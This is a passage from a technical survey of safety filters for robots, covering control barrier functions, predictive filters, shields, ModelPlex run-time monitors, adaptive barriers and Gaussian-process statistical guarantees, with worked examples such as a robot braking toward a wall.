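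Suppose the wall robot is 1.5 m from the wall and moving toward it at 2 m/s. Its brakes can deliver 2 m/s², so it needs 1 m to stop and has 0.5 m to spare. Its main controller requests an acceleration of 1 m/s² toward the wall. The controller runs every 0.1 s, and we assume no other delay for simplicity.

The filter predicts the next state and accepts the command if that state is in the safe set. Here the robot would be 1.295 m away at 2.1 m/s and would need 1.10 m to stop, so the filter passes the command unchanged. If the controller repeats the command at the next step, the filter rejects it and brakes fully.

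This filter interferes as little as possible, but its interventions are abrupt. If the controller keeps requesting 1 m/s², the robot brakes fully for five steps, accelerates for one and then brakes again. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard et al., 2025) tested a smoother alternative with human drivers in simulated motorsport and found that it preserved the drivers' sense of control better than a filter of this kind.

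**The CBF quadratic program.** This filter chooses the permitted command closest to the requested one, subject to the barrier condition derived earlier. It solves

minimise (u − 1)² subject to u ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

With α = 1 per second, the limit at this distance is −1.5 m/s², as in the earlier table. The filter therefore replaces the requested acceleration of 1 m/s² with braking at 1.5 m/s², although the switching filter would have allowed the request. With α = 6 per second, the limit would be 1 m/s², so the filter would allow the request.

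When a system has several control inputs, the filter can change some parts of a command and keep others. If a robot that controls its velocity directly heads diagonally toward a wall, the filter can reduce its speed toward the wall and keep its speed along the wall unchanged.

**Predictive filters.** A predictive filter looks for a backup plan from the state that the requested command would produce, instead of storing a safe set for all states. If it finds a plan, it accepts the command and stores the plan. Otherwise, it carries out the next step of the plan it already has.

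*Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) describes a filter that searches for backup plans by random sampling. Each plan must end in a set where the robot can stay safe indefinitely, such as standing still, so the planning horizon must exceed the stopping time. After accelerating to 2.1 m/s, the wall robot needs 1.05 s to stop, so with 0.1 s steps the filter must plan at least 11 steps ahead. A five-step plan would end with the robot still moving at 1.1 m/s.

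If the search misses every safe plan, the filter intervenes needlessly, but the robot stays safe because it can still follow the stored plan. Park and colleagues bound how large the share of safe plans in the sampling distribution can be when the filter intervenes. For example, if each sampled plan has a 5% chance of being safe, the chance that 100 independent samples include no safe plan is only 0.6%. Safe plans may pass an obstacle on either side, so the method keeps several groups of plans and pushes the groups apart to keep them from all ending up on one side. The safety proof assumes an exact model, no disturbances and a safe plan at the first step.

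If the system has finitely many states, designers can compute the permitted actions in advance by solving a game between the controller and its environment. The controller wins if the system never reaches a forbidden state. A shield then blocks every action that would let the environment force the system into such a state.

The grid robot from the previous section provides a simple example of a shield. At distance 6 and speed 3, the robot may only slow down. At distance 7 and speed 2, it may slow down or keep its speed, and at distance 7 and speed 1, all three actions are safe. During operation, the shield only looks up the current state in a table. For a real robot, however, each grid state stands for many physical states, and the designer must show that an action is safe from all of them.

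| Method | Prepared in advance | Work at each step | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | Safe set and fallback | Check the next state | Abrupt interventions |
| CBF program | Barrier function | Find the closest permitted command | Finding a valid barrier |
| Predictive filter | Model and a small final safe set | Search for a backup plan | Computing time |
| Shield | Table of permitted actions | Look up the state | The number of grid states |

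### A common structure

*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) shows that such filters differ mainly in how they monitor and intervene. The monitor may evaluate a stored function, such as a barrier, or simulate what would happen next, and the intervention may replace the command or adjust it. Every filter also relies on a fallback, even if the designer never writes one down. For example, the barrier condition in a CBF program guarantees that at least one safe input always exists, and the safe inputs form the fallback.

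The methods for enforcing a safe set are mathematically connected. A smooth value function from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is a valid control barrier function. A predictive filter becomes the least restrictive switching filter if its final set is the maximal safe set and its fallback is optimal.

A filter that used the maximal safe set would also let designers separate safety from performance completely. Hsu and colleagues prove that a main controller optimised behind such a filter performs as well as the best controller that accounts for safety itself. But computing this set exactly is impractical for most robots, so real filters also block some safe actions.

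### Fast enough for a motor

An electric motor's current can change so quickly that a filter has only microseconds to act. In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) built a CBF filter for a motor drive that updates every 150 µs. Evaluating the filter takes at most 28.04 µs.

They begin with a convex safe set that contains the desired operating point, and shrink or enlarge it around that point until its boundary passes through the current state. If the required scale is γ, the barrier is h = 1 − γ. A state 80% of the way to the boundary has h = 0.2. The filter then requires

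h(next state) ≥ (1 − s)h(current state),

where the designer chooses s between 0 and 1. With s = 0.2, the margin may shrink by at most 20% in each step, so the filter intervenes early and gently. With s = 1, the filter only prevents the system from leaving the set.

The motor has just two state variables, both currents, so the engineers could solve the quadratic program in advance for all cases. The solution consists of 127 regions, each with a simple formula. During operation, the processor finds the right region and evaluates its formula.

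The same approach took an average of 3.4 ms per step in a simulation of a chain of pendulums with ten state variables, updated every 100 ms. Computing a safe set as a zonotope took about one second, while a classical polytope method had not finished after 24 hours. These results apply to linear models with convex constraints. The theory also covers recovery from states slightly outside the safe set, but only the simulation tested this, because the motor never left its set.

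### Deriving the monitor from a proof

A filter is only as reliable as its model. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) turns a verified model into run-time checks of whether the real system still behaves like the model. Mitsch and colleagues used it to generate the ground-robot monitors described earlier.

The main example is a water tank with capacity m. A controller measures the water level x at least once every ε seconds and chooses a flow f, which is negative when the tank drains. The proof that the tank never overflows requires f ≤ (m − x)/ε. If a 10-litre tank contains 9.4 litres and ε is one second, the controller may add at most 0.6 litres per second, and the monitor rejects anything higher.

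If the controller chooses 0.5 litres per second, the tank should contain 9.9 litres one second later. A reading of 9.97 litres means the valve let in too much water or the sensor is wrong. The tank has not overflowed, but the proof no longer applies, so the monitor starts a fallback such as draining the tank.

The safety proof shows that every run of the model is safe. The monitor must check whether at least one run of the model leads from the last measured state to the current one. ModelPlex expresses this condition in differential dynamic logic and simplifies it to arithmetic that a processor can evaluate. KeYmaera X automates this process and produces a proof that the resulting monitor is correct.

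The fallback is guaranteed to work only if there is a known limit on how far the real system can deviate from the model. If the inlet can suddenly admit 50 litres per second, the tank may overflow before the next measurement. Without a known limit, the monitor can still detect a deviation at the next measurement, but the fallback may start too late.

In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) used three theorem provers to extend the chain of proof from the model of the system's motion to the executable program. They tested the resulting controller and monitors on ordinary robot hardware. The monitors still have to check whether the model fits the physical world.

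### Robots that get stuck

A filter that keeps a robot safe can also prevent it from reaching its goal. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada, 2020) simulated a point that had to reach the origin without entering a circle of radius 1.5 centred at (0, 3). The controller combined the barrier condition with a softer requirement to approach the goal. Several runs ended at the top of the circle, (0, 4.5), including one that started well away from there, at (4, 4).

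The controller in this example weighted sideways error six times as heavily as vertical error. It therefore moved the point quickly to the vertical line through the goal and then down against the circular obstacle, where the point got stuck. Going around would have required moving sideways, which would have increased the more heavily weighted error. With equal weights, a point exactly on the line would still get stuck, but any small sideways displacement would grow and carry it around the obstacle.

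*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyses the case in which a filter modifies a controller that would reach its goal on its own. New resting points can appear only on the boundary of the safe set, where the filter's correction cancels the motion the controller would cause. The positions of these points don't depend on α, so a designer cannot remove them by making the filter intervene later. For systems with two state variables and a bounded obstacle, the paper shows that there is an odd number of such points, at least one of them a saddle point, which attracts only exceptional trajectories. Other points can attract a whole region of starting states. In one of the paper's examples, with a non-convex obstacle, such an attracting point exists for every controller that would otherwise reach the goal.

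Changes to the controller can help. When the robot is near the obstacle, Reis and colleagues rotate the function that measures progress to the goal, and every run in their simulations then reached the goal. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) gives a modified program that removes all unwanted resting points inside the safe set, but only some of those on its boundary. A planner that chooses a route around the obstacle would address the cause more directly.

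### Too much caution

A filter that assumes the worst about everyone nearby may leave a robot with nowhere to go. Hsu and colleagues recall early robots that froze in crowds and prototype self-driving cars that took the exit ramp after failing to merge onto a moderately busy motorway. The 2017 edition of ASTM's standard warned that false alarms undermine users' confidence, and suggested that repeated interventions in one mission may indicate a faulty main controller.

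A better filter can often reduce caution without weakening the guarantee. If a person may walk toward the wall robot at 1 m/s, the robot needs 2.3 m of clearance when moving at 2 m/s but only 0.46 m at 0.5 m/s, so it could move slowly through a crowd instead of standing still. Larger safe sets and stronger fallbacks also reduce interventions. But if people may behave as the contract assumes, removing the remaining caution would make the robot less safe.

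### When no permitted command exists

A quadratic program has no solution if its constraints contradict each other. Suppose the barrier for the wall requires the robot to brake at 1.5 m/s² or harder, while a barrier for a vehicle close behind the robot allows at most 1 m/s². Each barrier may be valid by itself, but no command satisfies both. The designer has to compute a safe set for both constraints together, which may require the robot to slow down earlier or keep farther ahead of the vehicle.

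Hsu and colleagues note that a predictive filter can use its stored plan when its optimisation fails. A CBF program has no stored plan, so its designer must either prove that a solution always exists within the machine's input limits or provide a separate fallback.

### Late commands and shared errors

Large models can take a long time to choose an action. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that the world keeps changing during this computation, so an action can be out of date before the robot carries it out. A fast filter can check the late command against the newest measurement, so the model's delay needn't endanger the robot. The filter's safety margin still has to cover the filter's own delay.

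A monitor is much less useful if it fails together with the main controller. If both rely on a sensor that reports distances 0.3 m too long, the monitor will approve commands that lead to a collision. The input manager in ASTM's architecture can check independently measured quantities against a model. For example, if a robot moves toward a wall at 2 m/s, the measured distance should shrink by 0.2 m every tenth of a second. This test would catch a frozen sensor but not a constant error of 0.3 m, because the measured distance would still shrink at the right rate. Detecting that error requires a second sensor, preferably of a different kind.

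The monitor and the fallback can also rely on the same wrong assumption about the brakes. A brake test before each shift could reveal the error before an emergency, but it would not reveal a wet patch that the robot meets later.

### When stopping is unsafe

The wall robot can always stay safe by stopping, but many machines cannot. A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying until it can land. The 2017 edition of ASTM's standard therefore lists recovery actions such as returning to level flight, landing, and deploying a flight recovery system.

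Humanoid robots have a similar problem on the ground, because a walking humanoid falls when its motors lose power, and the fall may be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* contrasts them with a fixed industrial arm, which engineers can usually make safe by cutting its power. If a robot with its centre of mass 0.9 m above the ground is leaning 2 degrees when the power fails, it will be leaning about 30 degrees a second later, even if its legs stay stiff.

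To stop without falling, the robot must keep controlling its balance. In a standard simplified model, a robot of this height walking at 1 m/s must put a foot about 0.3 m in front of its centre of mass to come to rest. Its safe set therefore depends on its balance and where it can step, as well as its distance from people. If a person is standing where the foot needs to go, the robot may have no safe way to stop.

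Four-legged robots also need room to stop. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* tells users of one such robot to allow up to about 1 m for a safety stop on flat ground, and possibly more on slopes or uneven floors.

Keeping people at a distance would reduce the danger from a fall, but it conflicts with the purpose of many humanoids. In Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion*, the roboticist Melonee Wise notes that mobile warehouse robots stop when a person comes too close, whereas humanoids are valuable mainly because they can touch and handle things. A humanoid could instead adopt a more stable posture. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Agility Robotics' latest humanoid drops to its knees when a person comes around a corner. Kneeling reduces the distance the robot can fall, but it requires time, space and working motors.

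Existing standards did not cover these machines. BSI, Britain's standards body, says that the rules for driverless industrial trucks exclude them and that the rules for industrial robots do not address the risks of moving around. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, still a committee draft in 2026, covers robots that could become unstable without power. It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access.

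Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that automation teams must define approved exit states for their robots, so that withdrawing permission to operate does not create a new hazard. For example, a humanoid might kneel if its hands are empty, but put down a heavy box first if it is carrying one. Both responses require a working battery, motors and balance controller. A separate emergency battery could cover a failure of the main one, but if a leg motor fails in mid-step, the robot may have no way to stay upright.

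## Worst-case guarantees when the model or the controller changes

A safety proof applies to one model, one safe set and one rule about which actions are allowed. Any of these can change once a robot is in use. A learning controller changes its policy, the rule it uses to pick actions. Engineers correct a model that doesn't match measurements, and customers ask for stricter safety rules. The table shows how much of the proof still holds after each change.

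| Change | What survives | What engineers must redo |
|---|---|---|
| The policy learns behind a fixed, verified filter | The whole safety proof | Any proof that the robot reaches its goal |
| The model inside the filter is updated | General theorems, and proofs that leave the changed quantity as a symbol | The safe set for the new model, and the check that the robot is inside it |
| The safe set or the contract changes | Proofs about components whose own contracts stay the same | The invariance proof, the fit with other contracts, and the move from the old set to the new one |

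### Learning behind a fixed filter

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) applies the kind of shield described in the previous section to a reinforcement learner, a program that improves by trial and error. The proof covers every action the shield permits, so the guarantee holds during and after training, however slowly the learner improves.

However, learning can make a false assumption more dangerous. Suppose the old policy usually kept the robot 1.5 m from the wall when driving at 2 m/s, and a new policy, rewarded for saving time, keeps it only 1.05 m away. Both distances satisfy the safe set's 1 m minimum at that speed. If the floor is wet and the brakes deliver only 1.5 m/s², the robot stops in time under the old policy but hits the wall at about 0.9 m/s under the new one. The proof is equally valid for both policies, but safety under the new policy depends much more on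 the brakes working as assumed.

### A heavier robot or a stricter contract

Suppose the wall robot weighs 60 kg and its brakes can exert 120 N, so it can decelerate at the usual 2 m/s². A 20 kg payload cuts this to 1.5 m/s², and the distance needed to stop from 2 m/s rises from 1 m to 1.33 m. If the loaded robot is moving at 2 m/s and is 1.1 m from the wall, it is inside the old set but will hit the wall at about 0.8 m/s even with full braking. The old set is no longer safe, and a filter that still uses it will allow commands that lead to a collision.

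How much work the update takes depends on how engineers wrote the proof. The KeYmaera proofs described earlier treat the braking strength b as a symbol, so engineers only need to substitute the new number. A neural barrier function or a grid solution is computed for particular dynamics, so engineers must at least rerun the verifier and may have to compute a new set.

The robot must also be inside the new set when the change happens. Loading it only while it is standing still meets this condition, because at zero speed both sets require only that d is at least 0. If the braking strength drops during a drive, the robot may have no safe action left.

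A change of contract leaves more options, because the physics stays the same. Suppose a customer wants the unloaded robot to stay at least 0.5 m from the wall, so that at 2 m/s it must be at least 1.5 m away to stop in time. A robot that is 1.2 m away at that speed when the request arrives cannot comply immediately, but it can stop 0.2 m from the wall under the old contract, back away, and then switch to the new one. If the new contract is less demanding, so that the old one refines it, no new safety proof is necessary.

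### Planning for the worst value

Robust control uses one safe set that works for every value in a known range. If the payload can be anything from 0 to 20 kg, the braking strength is between 1.5 and 2 m/s², and the filter always uses 1.5. This also covers a load that changes during a drive, because full braking is never weaker than 1.5 m/s². However, at 2 m/s an unloaded robot keeps 0.33 m more distance than it needs.

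Measurements can reduce the required distance. Suppose the unloaded robot brakes at half strength and measures a deceleration of 1 m/s², with an error of at most 0.05 m/s². If braking is proportional to the command, full braking must produce a deceleration between 1.9 and 2.1 m/s². Only values from 1.9 to 2 m/s² fit both this result and the original range, so the required distance falls from 1.33 m to 1.05 m.

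This method, called set-membership identification, keeps every parameter value consistent with all the measurements so far. New data can only remove values, so the required distance never rises, and a robot inside the safe set is still inside after an update. But the method assumes the parameter stays constant. If someone adds a box after the brake test, the filter must return to the full range of values before the robot moves again.

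*Robust Control Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Control Systems with Uncertainty* (Cohen, Belta and Tron, 2022) combines robust barriers with this kind of identification. The method guarantees safety while the range of possible parameter values shrinks, even when the unknown parameters change how strongly the control input acts, as a payload does. The paper illustrates it with two numerical examples.

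### Adapting an estimate

An adaptive controller works with a single estimate of the unknown parameter and adjusts it continuously. Taylor and Ames (2019), in *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, consider systems of the form

ẋ = f(x) + F(x)θ + g(x)u,

where θ is an unknown constant and the functions f, F and g are known. This form covers unknown friction or a steady wind. It doesn't cover the payload, which changes g.

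As a simple example, suppose a conveyor belt carries a robot toward a wall at an unknown speed θ between 0 and 0.5 m/s. The robot directly chooses its own speed u toward the wall, relative to the belt, so its distance d from the wall changes at the rate ḋ = −u − θ. The robot estimates the belt's speed as θ̂, with error θ̃ = θ − θ̂.

The barrier function is h = d. The update law changes the estimate in whichever direction makes the controller more cautious about h. In general it is

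dθ̂/dt = −Γ(∂h/∂x F)ᵀ,

where the matrix Γ, called the gain, sets the speed of adaptation. For the conveyor robot this means that θ̂ rises at a constant rate γ.

The proof uses a second function that subtracts a penalty for the error:

H = h − ½θ̃ᵀΓ⁻¹θ̃, which here is d − θ̃²/(2γ).

Since θ is constant, θ̃ falls at the rate γ, and the penalty term contributes +θ̃ to the rate of change of H. Therefore

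Ḣ = −u − θ + θ̃ = −u − θ̂.

The unknown θ has cancelled out. The controller can keep H from falling by choosing u no higher than −θ̂, which requires only the estimate. If H starts at or above 0, it stays there, and so

h ≥ ½θ̃ᵀΓ⁻¹θ̃ ≥ 0.

The proof only requires the robot's distance from the wall to be large enough to cover whatever error remains in the estimate, so the estimate need not converge to the true value.

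Suppose the belt moves at 0.5 m/s, the estimate starts at 0, γ is 0.5 m/s², and the robot backs away at exactly its estimated belt speed. The belt carries it 0.25 m closer to the wall during the one second the estimate takes to reach the true speed, so the robot must start at least 0.25 m from the wall. This distance equals the initial penalty, θ̃²/(2γ) = 0.25/1. The formula has the same form as the stopping distance v²/(2b), with the error in place of the speed and the adaptation rate in place of the braking strength.

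### Letting the robot approach the boundary

Taylor and Ames's condition prevents H from falling, so it restricts a robot even when it is far from the wall, much like the barrier certificates discussed earlier. In a cruise-control simulation, they avoided this by making h constant at larger distances. The car kept a gap of at least 1.8 seconds even though its initial friction estimates were ten times too high.

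Replacing the condition with the usual ḣ ≥ −α(h) does not guarantee safety. Taylor and Ames give a counterexample, ẋ = θ + u, in which x must stay between −1 and 1. With the weaker condition, the state and the estimate settle into an oscillation that repeatedly takes x outside these limits. This happens because α(h) does not depend on the estimation error, so the condition allows H to fall too fast.

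Lopez, Slotine and How (2020), in *Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions*, solve this by subtracting the largest possible penalty. If ϑ is the largest possible error, the conveyor robot's condition becomes

−u − θ̂ ≥ −α(h − ϑ²/(2γ)).

The expression in brackets never exceeds H, because the actual error never exceeds ϑ. The condition therefore implies Ḣ ≥ −α(H), so H cannot become negative. The robot may now approach the wall, but it backs off when it comes within the margin ϑ²/(2γ).

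Lopez and colleagues also state that the tightened set, h ≥ ½ϑᵀΓ⁻¹ϑ, is invariant. The conveyor robot is a counterexample, because if it starts exactly 0.25 m from the wall and underestimates the belt's speed, it immediately drifts closer. Their proof does establish the weaker bound, which uses the actual error and is enough to keep the robot from hitting the wall.

A designer can shrink the margin by increasing γ or reducing ϑ. Making γ ten times as large cuts the margin from 25 cm to 2.5 cm, but very fast adaptation can cause oscillations. Lopez and colleagues therefore prefer to reduce ϑ with set-membership identification. If the conveyor robot measures a belt speed of 0.3 m/s with an error of at most 0.1 m/s, the possible range shrinks to 0.2–0.4 m/s. The largest possible error falls from 0.5 to 0.2 m/s, and the margin from 25 cm to 4 cm.

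The method was tested on a simulated aircraft with two unknown aerodynamic parameters and a pitch-rate limit of 50 degrees per second. During a half loop, the data narrowed the two parameter ranges by 63% and 90.5%, and the aircraft used 97.9% of the permitted pitch rate. In a gentler manoeuvre, the ranges narrowed by only 16.5% and 77.3%, because the motion provided less information about the parameters. The margin therefore need not shrink to zero, although the theorem states that the tightened set converges to the original one.

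### How much the update law contributes

The conveyor example suggests that data can matter more than the update law. Suppose the belt moves at only 0.1 m/s, and the robot moves as close to the wall as its filter allows, with α = 1 per second. With a robust filter that always assumes 0.5 m/s, the robot settles 0.40 m from the wall. With the condition of Lopez and colleagues and no data, the estimate keeps rising until it reaches the limit of 0.5 m/s, and the robot settles 0.65 m away. The estimate rises because the belt pushes the robot toward the wall, whatever the belt's actual speed.

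If a measurement narrows the range to 0–0.2 m/s, the robust filter lets the robot settle at 0.10 m and the adaptive filter at 0.14 m. In this example, all of the improvement comes from the measurement. The update law may help more in systems where a parameter sometimes pushes toward the boundary and sometimes away from it, because the estimate can then fall as well as rise.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Recursive Estimation in Adaptive Safety-Critical Control* (2023) reports that applying classical adaptive methods directly to barrier functions can make controllers too cautious, and that later work reduced this caution with robust methods. *Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate* (2025) extends the robust adaptive approach to discrete-time systems with unknown parameters and bounded disturbances.

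### Composite adaptive barriers

Kamaldar (2026), in *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty*, adds prediction errors to the update law, so that the estimate also responds to how the system actually moves. The method combines safety, progress toward a target and estimation error in one function:

V = −ln(h/(1 + h)) + κ × (distance-like measure from the target) + ½θ̃ᵀΓ⁻¹θ̃.

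The first term goes to infinity as h approaches 0. The update law cancels the effects of the unknown parameters, and the remaining terms can raise V only at a bounded rate over any finite time. V therefore cannot become infinite in finite time, so h never reaches 0. As in the earlier proofs, the estimate need not converge.

The proof assumes that the parameters are constant, that their size has a known upper limit, and that the control input can directly affect ḣ everywhere in the safe set. It also requires a measurement of the state's rate of change, with any bounded error. The proof that a suitable command always exists does not include limits on the motors or brakes, although the simulations do.

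Kamaldar compared the method with a robust filter in three simulations:

- **Cruise control with unknown drag:** The adaptive car's average spare distance was 0.53 m, compared with 6.27 m for the robust one. The drag estimates did not converge, but the car never broke the distance rule.
- **A wheeled robot with unknown drift:** It reached its target in 7.42 s instead of 8.40 s.
- **A drone in an unknown crosswind:** It flew through a 0.4 m gap between two obstacles. The robust filter stopped before the gap because its margins around the obstacles overlapped.

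The robust filter in these tests assumed the full parameter range throughout, so the results do not show that the method is better than a robust filter whose range shrinks as data is collected.

The drone also avoided an obstacle by only about 0.2 mm, calculated from its reported margin of 0.04 m, which is the square root of a difference between squared distances. The proof allows such a small gap because it assumes continuous control and an exactly known position. A real drone with a sampled controller would need a larger margin, and Kamaldar calls hardware tests essential.

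### Filtering a reference model

Many aircraft controllers use a reference model, a simulated system with known, well-behaved dynamics. An adaptive controller makes the real machine follow it. *Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties* (Autenrieb, Fisher and Annaswamy, 2026) applies the safety filter to this reference model, so the filter can work with known equations.

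The real machine may be closer to danger than its reference, so the filter adds a margin that grows with the tracking error, the difference between their two states. As the controller adapts and the error shrinks, the filter becomes less restrictive. But part of the margin depends on the assumed limits on the parameter errors, so it remains even when the machine follows its reference perfectly.

The method applies to linear systems and allows for actuators of unknown strength, so it could cover a loss of braking. It requires known limits on the parameter errors and on actuator strength. It also assumes that a zero reference command is safe wherever the command has too little influence on the barrier to outweigh the uncertainty. Autenrieb and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated quadrotor whose dynamics and actuator strength had been altered and which had to fly around a spherical obstacle.

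### When the whole model is learned

Some systems learn all of their dynamics from data, not just a few parameters. *Safe-by-Design Learning via Energy-based Neural Networks* (Betteti, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2026) presents a neural network whose structure includes an energy function. A low-energy region is invariant if, everywhere on its boundary, the model loses energy at least as fast as the inputs can add it. For example, if the model loses at least 2 units per second on the boundary and an input of size 1 adds at most 4 units per second, the region is invariant for all inputs up to size 0.5.

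After retraining, the designer must recalculate this limit but does not need a separate neural barrier function. The guarantee still applies only to the learned model, and extending it to the real system requires a bound on the difference between the two. If model error could add another 1 unit per second in the example, the largest permitted input would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. The experiments include a model of a small drone with 12 state variables.

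### Updating the proof along with the model

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) defines updates that take a model and its proof script and produce a new model with a new script that the theorem prover can check. The simplest update inserts a measured braking strength into a proof like the one for the wall robot. Others add a disturbance to the dynamics or make a stationary obstacle move in a circle, and adjust the controller to match.

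These updates take a lot of computation, so preparing several verified models in advance is easiest. During operation, the learner may take an action only if every remaining model classifies it as safe. After each step, the algorithm discards any model that is inconsistent with what happened. The system stays safe if one of the original models is accurate.

The wall robot could keep two models, one with b = 2 m/s² and one with b = 1.5 m/s². It starts by assuming the longer stopping distance, brakes once while it has plenty of room, and discards the model that doesn't fit the result. An active version of the algorithm favours actions that, like this test braking, distinguish between models.

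In a cruise-control simulation with an unknown error in the car's acceleration, the algorithm caused no safety violations in 1,000 training episodes. Justified speculative control, an earlier method from Fulton and Platzer's *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), had 204 more crashes.

### Justified speculative control

Justified speculative control uses one verified model and the ModelPlex monitors described in the previous section. While the observations match the model, the learner must choose from the verified actions. After a mismatch, it may choose any action.

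Once the system leaves the conditions that the model describes, the safety proof no longer applies, so even the verified actions have no guarantee. Fulton and Platzer argue that the learner is then justified in trying other actions, and they reward it for returning to the modeled conditions. In their preliminary experiments, this reduced the number of unsafe states but did not guarantee safety.

A conventional fallback would often be better. If the wall robot's monitor detects a wet floor, full braking is still the best action, and a learner that is free to accelerate can only do worse. Letting the learner choose freely makes more sense when the verified action may cause the danger, as when hard braking could make a vehicle skid.

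### When the known bound is wrong

All the methods for changing models need some limit on what may change. The table lists what the designer must supply.

| Source | What may be unknown | What the designer must know | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and Ames | Constant parameters | The largest initial estimation error | Simulated cruise control |
| Lopez and colleagues | Constant parameters | Parameter ranges, and a limit on measurement error | Simulated aircraft |
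| Cohen and colleagues | Parameters, including those that scale the input | Initial parameter ranges | Two numerical examples |
| Kamaldar | Constant parameters | An upper limit on their size | Simulated car, robot and drone |
| Autenrieb and colleagues | Linear dynamics and actuator strength | Limits on the parameter errors and actuator strength | Simulated quadrotor |
| Fulton and Platzer | Which model is accurate | A list that contains an accurate model | Simulated driving tasks |

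If the limit is too generous, the robot is usually more cautious than necessary, but if it is too tight, the proof no longer applies. Suppose the conveyor belt moves at 0.8 m/s when the assumed limit is 0.5 m/s. By the earlier rule, the robot would need 0.64 m for its estimate to catch up, but it has only 0.25 m, so it hits the wall after about a third of a second.

Set-membership identification can also discard the true value. If the belt moves at 0.5 m/s but a faulty sensor reads 0.3 m/s, the algorithm keeps only 0.2–0.4 m/s. It never adds values back, so later measurements cannot restore the true one. If later measurements rule out every remaining value, the designer knows that an assumption is false, and the robot can switch to its fallback.

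The algorithm with several verified models needs similar protection, in the form of a fallback for when no model remains. If the wall robot's brakes deliver only 1.2 m/s², the first braking test eliminates both of its models. As published, the algorithm then permits every action, because it has no model left to reject any.

When no one can justify a limit that always holds, engineers can estimate one that holds with a stated probability, as the next section explains. They can often check a payload limit directly. For example, a scale on the wall robot could prevent it from starting with more than 20 kg on board. The robot is standing still during this check, so it needs no distance to stop.

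## Statistical guarantees estimated from sampled runs

If engineers don't know how weak the wall robot's brakes might become on a wet floor, they have no worst-case limit on which to base a proof. They can still run the robot many times and draw a statistical conclusion. For example, they might conclude with 95% confidence that this controller causes a collision in at most 5% of runs in this warehouse from this range of starting positions.

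The 5% refers to the risk, the share of future runs that would end in a collision. The 95% means that a controller with a risk above 5% would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. The claim does not cover other controllers, warehouses or starting positions.

The percentage in a guarantee can refer to a single state, a control step, a whole run or a long-run average, and these are very different guarantees. If the model error exceeds its margin in 5% of control steps, a run of 500 steps contains 25 such errors on average.

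### Gaussian-process models

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Engineers can use one to learn the model error, which is the difference between a robot's actual and predicted motion. At each state, the Gaussian process gives an estimate μ of the error and a standard deviation σ, which is small near past measurements and grows away from them. Engineers then assume the error lies within μ ± βσ. Choosing a larger β is more cautious because it widens this range.

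Suppose the wall robot's brakes seem to be 0.2 m/s² weaker than the model predicts on one stretch of floor, with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s². Setting β = 2 gives a range of 0 to 0.4 m/s² for the loss. The filter therefore assumes 1.6 m/s² of braking and reserves 1.25 m to stop from 2 m/s.

In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017), Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues take the interval that contains the error with 95% probability at each point of a grid. They then use Hamilton–Jacobi reachability to compute a safe set that remains valid for any error within these intervals.

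The 95% probability applies to the interval at each state separately. If the errors at 20 places along a route were independent, the probability that all 20 intervals were right would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Errors at neighbouring states are usually correlated, which raises this figure, but the joint probability is hard to compute. The numerical methods available to Fisac and colleagues could handle only about 25 points at once.

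They therefore added a check that runs during flight. After each measurement, the robot recalculates the probability that the error at its current state lies within the interval used for the safe set. If this probability falls below a threshold, the fallback takes over. This gives only a local guarantee, because the intervals may still be wrong at states the robot reaches later.

In one test, a quadrotor recomputed its safe set after 10 seconds of flight, and the new set was too large because it was based on so little data. The check detected errors near the edge of the intervals and kept the quadrotor away from the ground until a better set was ready. In another test, a fan created a disturbance that was not in the model's data. The quadrotor avoided the airflow when the check was on and repeatedly hit the ground when it was off.

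In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) assume that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true dynamics stay within βσ of the estimate simultaneously for all states, actions and amounts of data. Because this bound covers every action, it still holds when the policy changes. Their algorithm improves the policy, computes a region from which the system is sure to return to its target, and collects more data inside that region.

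One way to satisfy the assumption is to use

β = B + 4R√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)),

where R is the noise level and γ measures how much the data could reveal about the unknown function. B is an upper limit on the function's norm, which measures how large and how irregular it is. With R = 0.1, γ = 10 and δ = 5%, β is about 2.5 if B = 1 and 6.5 if B = 5. Reducing δ to 0.1% adds only about 0.2. A high confidence level therefore costs little in this example, while a mistake about B matters a great deal.

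### Objections to the Gaussian-process bounds

Berkenkamp and colleagues set β to 2 in their own pendulum simulation, and they acknowledge that this gives a guarantee for each state but not for all states jointly. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, found the same practice in a related field, where algorithms tune a controller by trying only settings they predict to be safe. To their knowledge, all earlier implementations of popular SafeOpt-type algorithms replaced the theoretical β with a heuristic, usually the constant 2, and so lost the guarantee.

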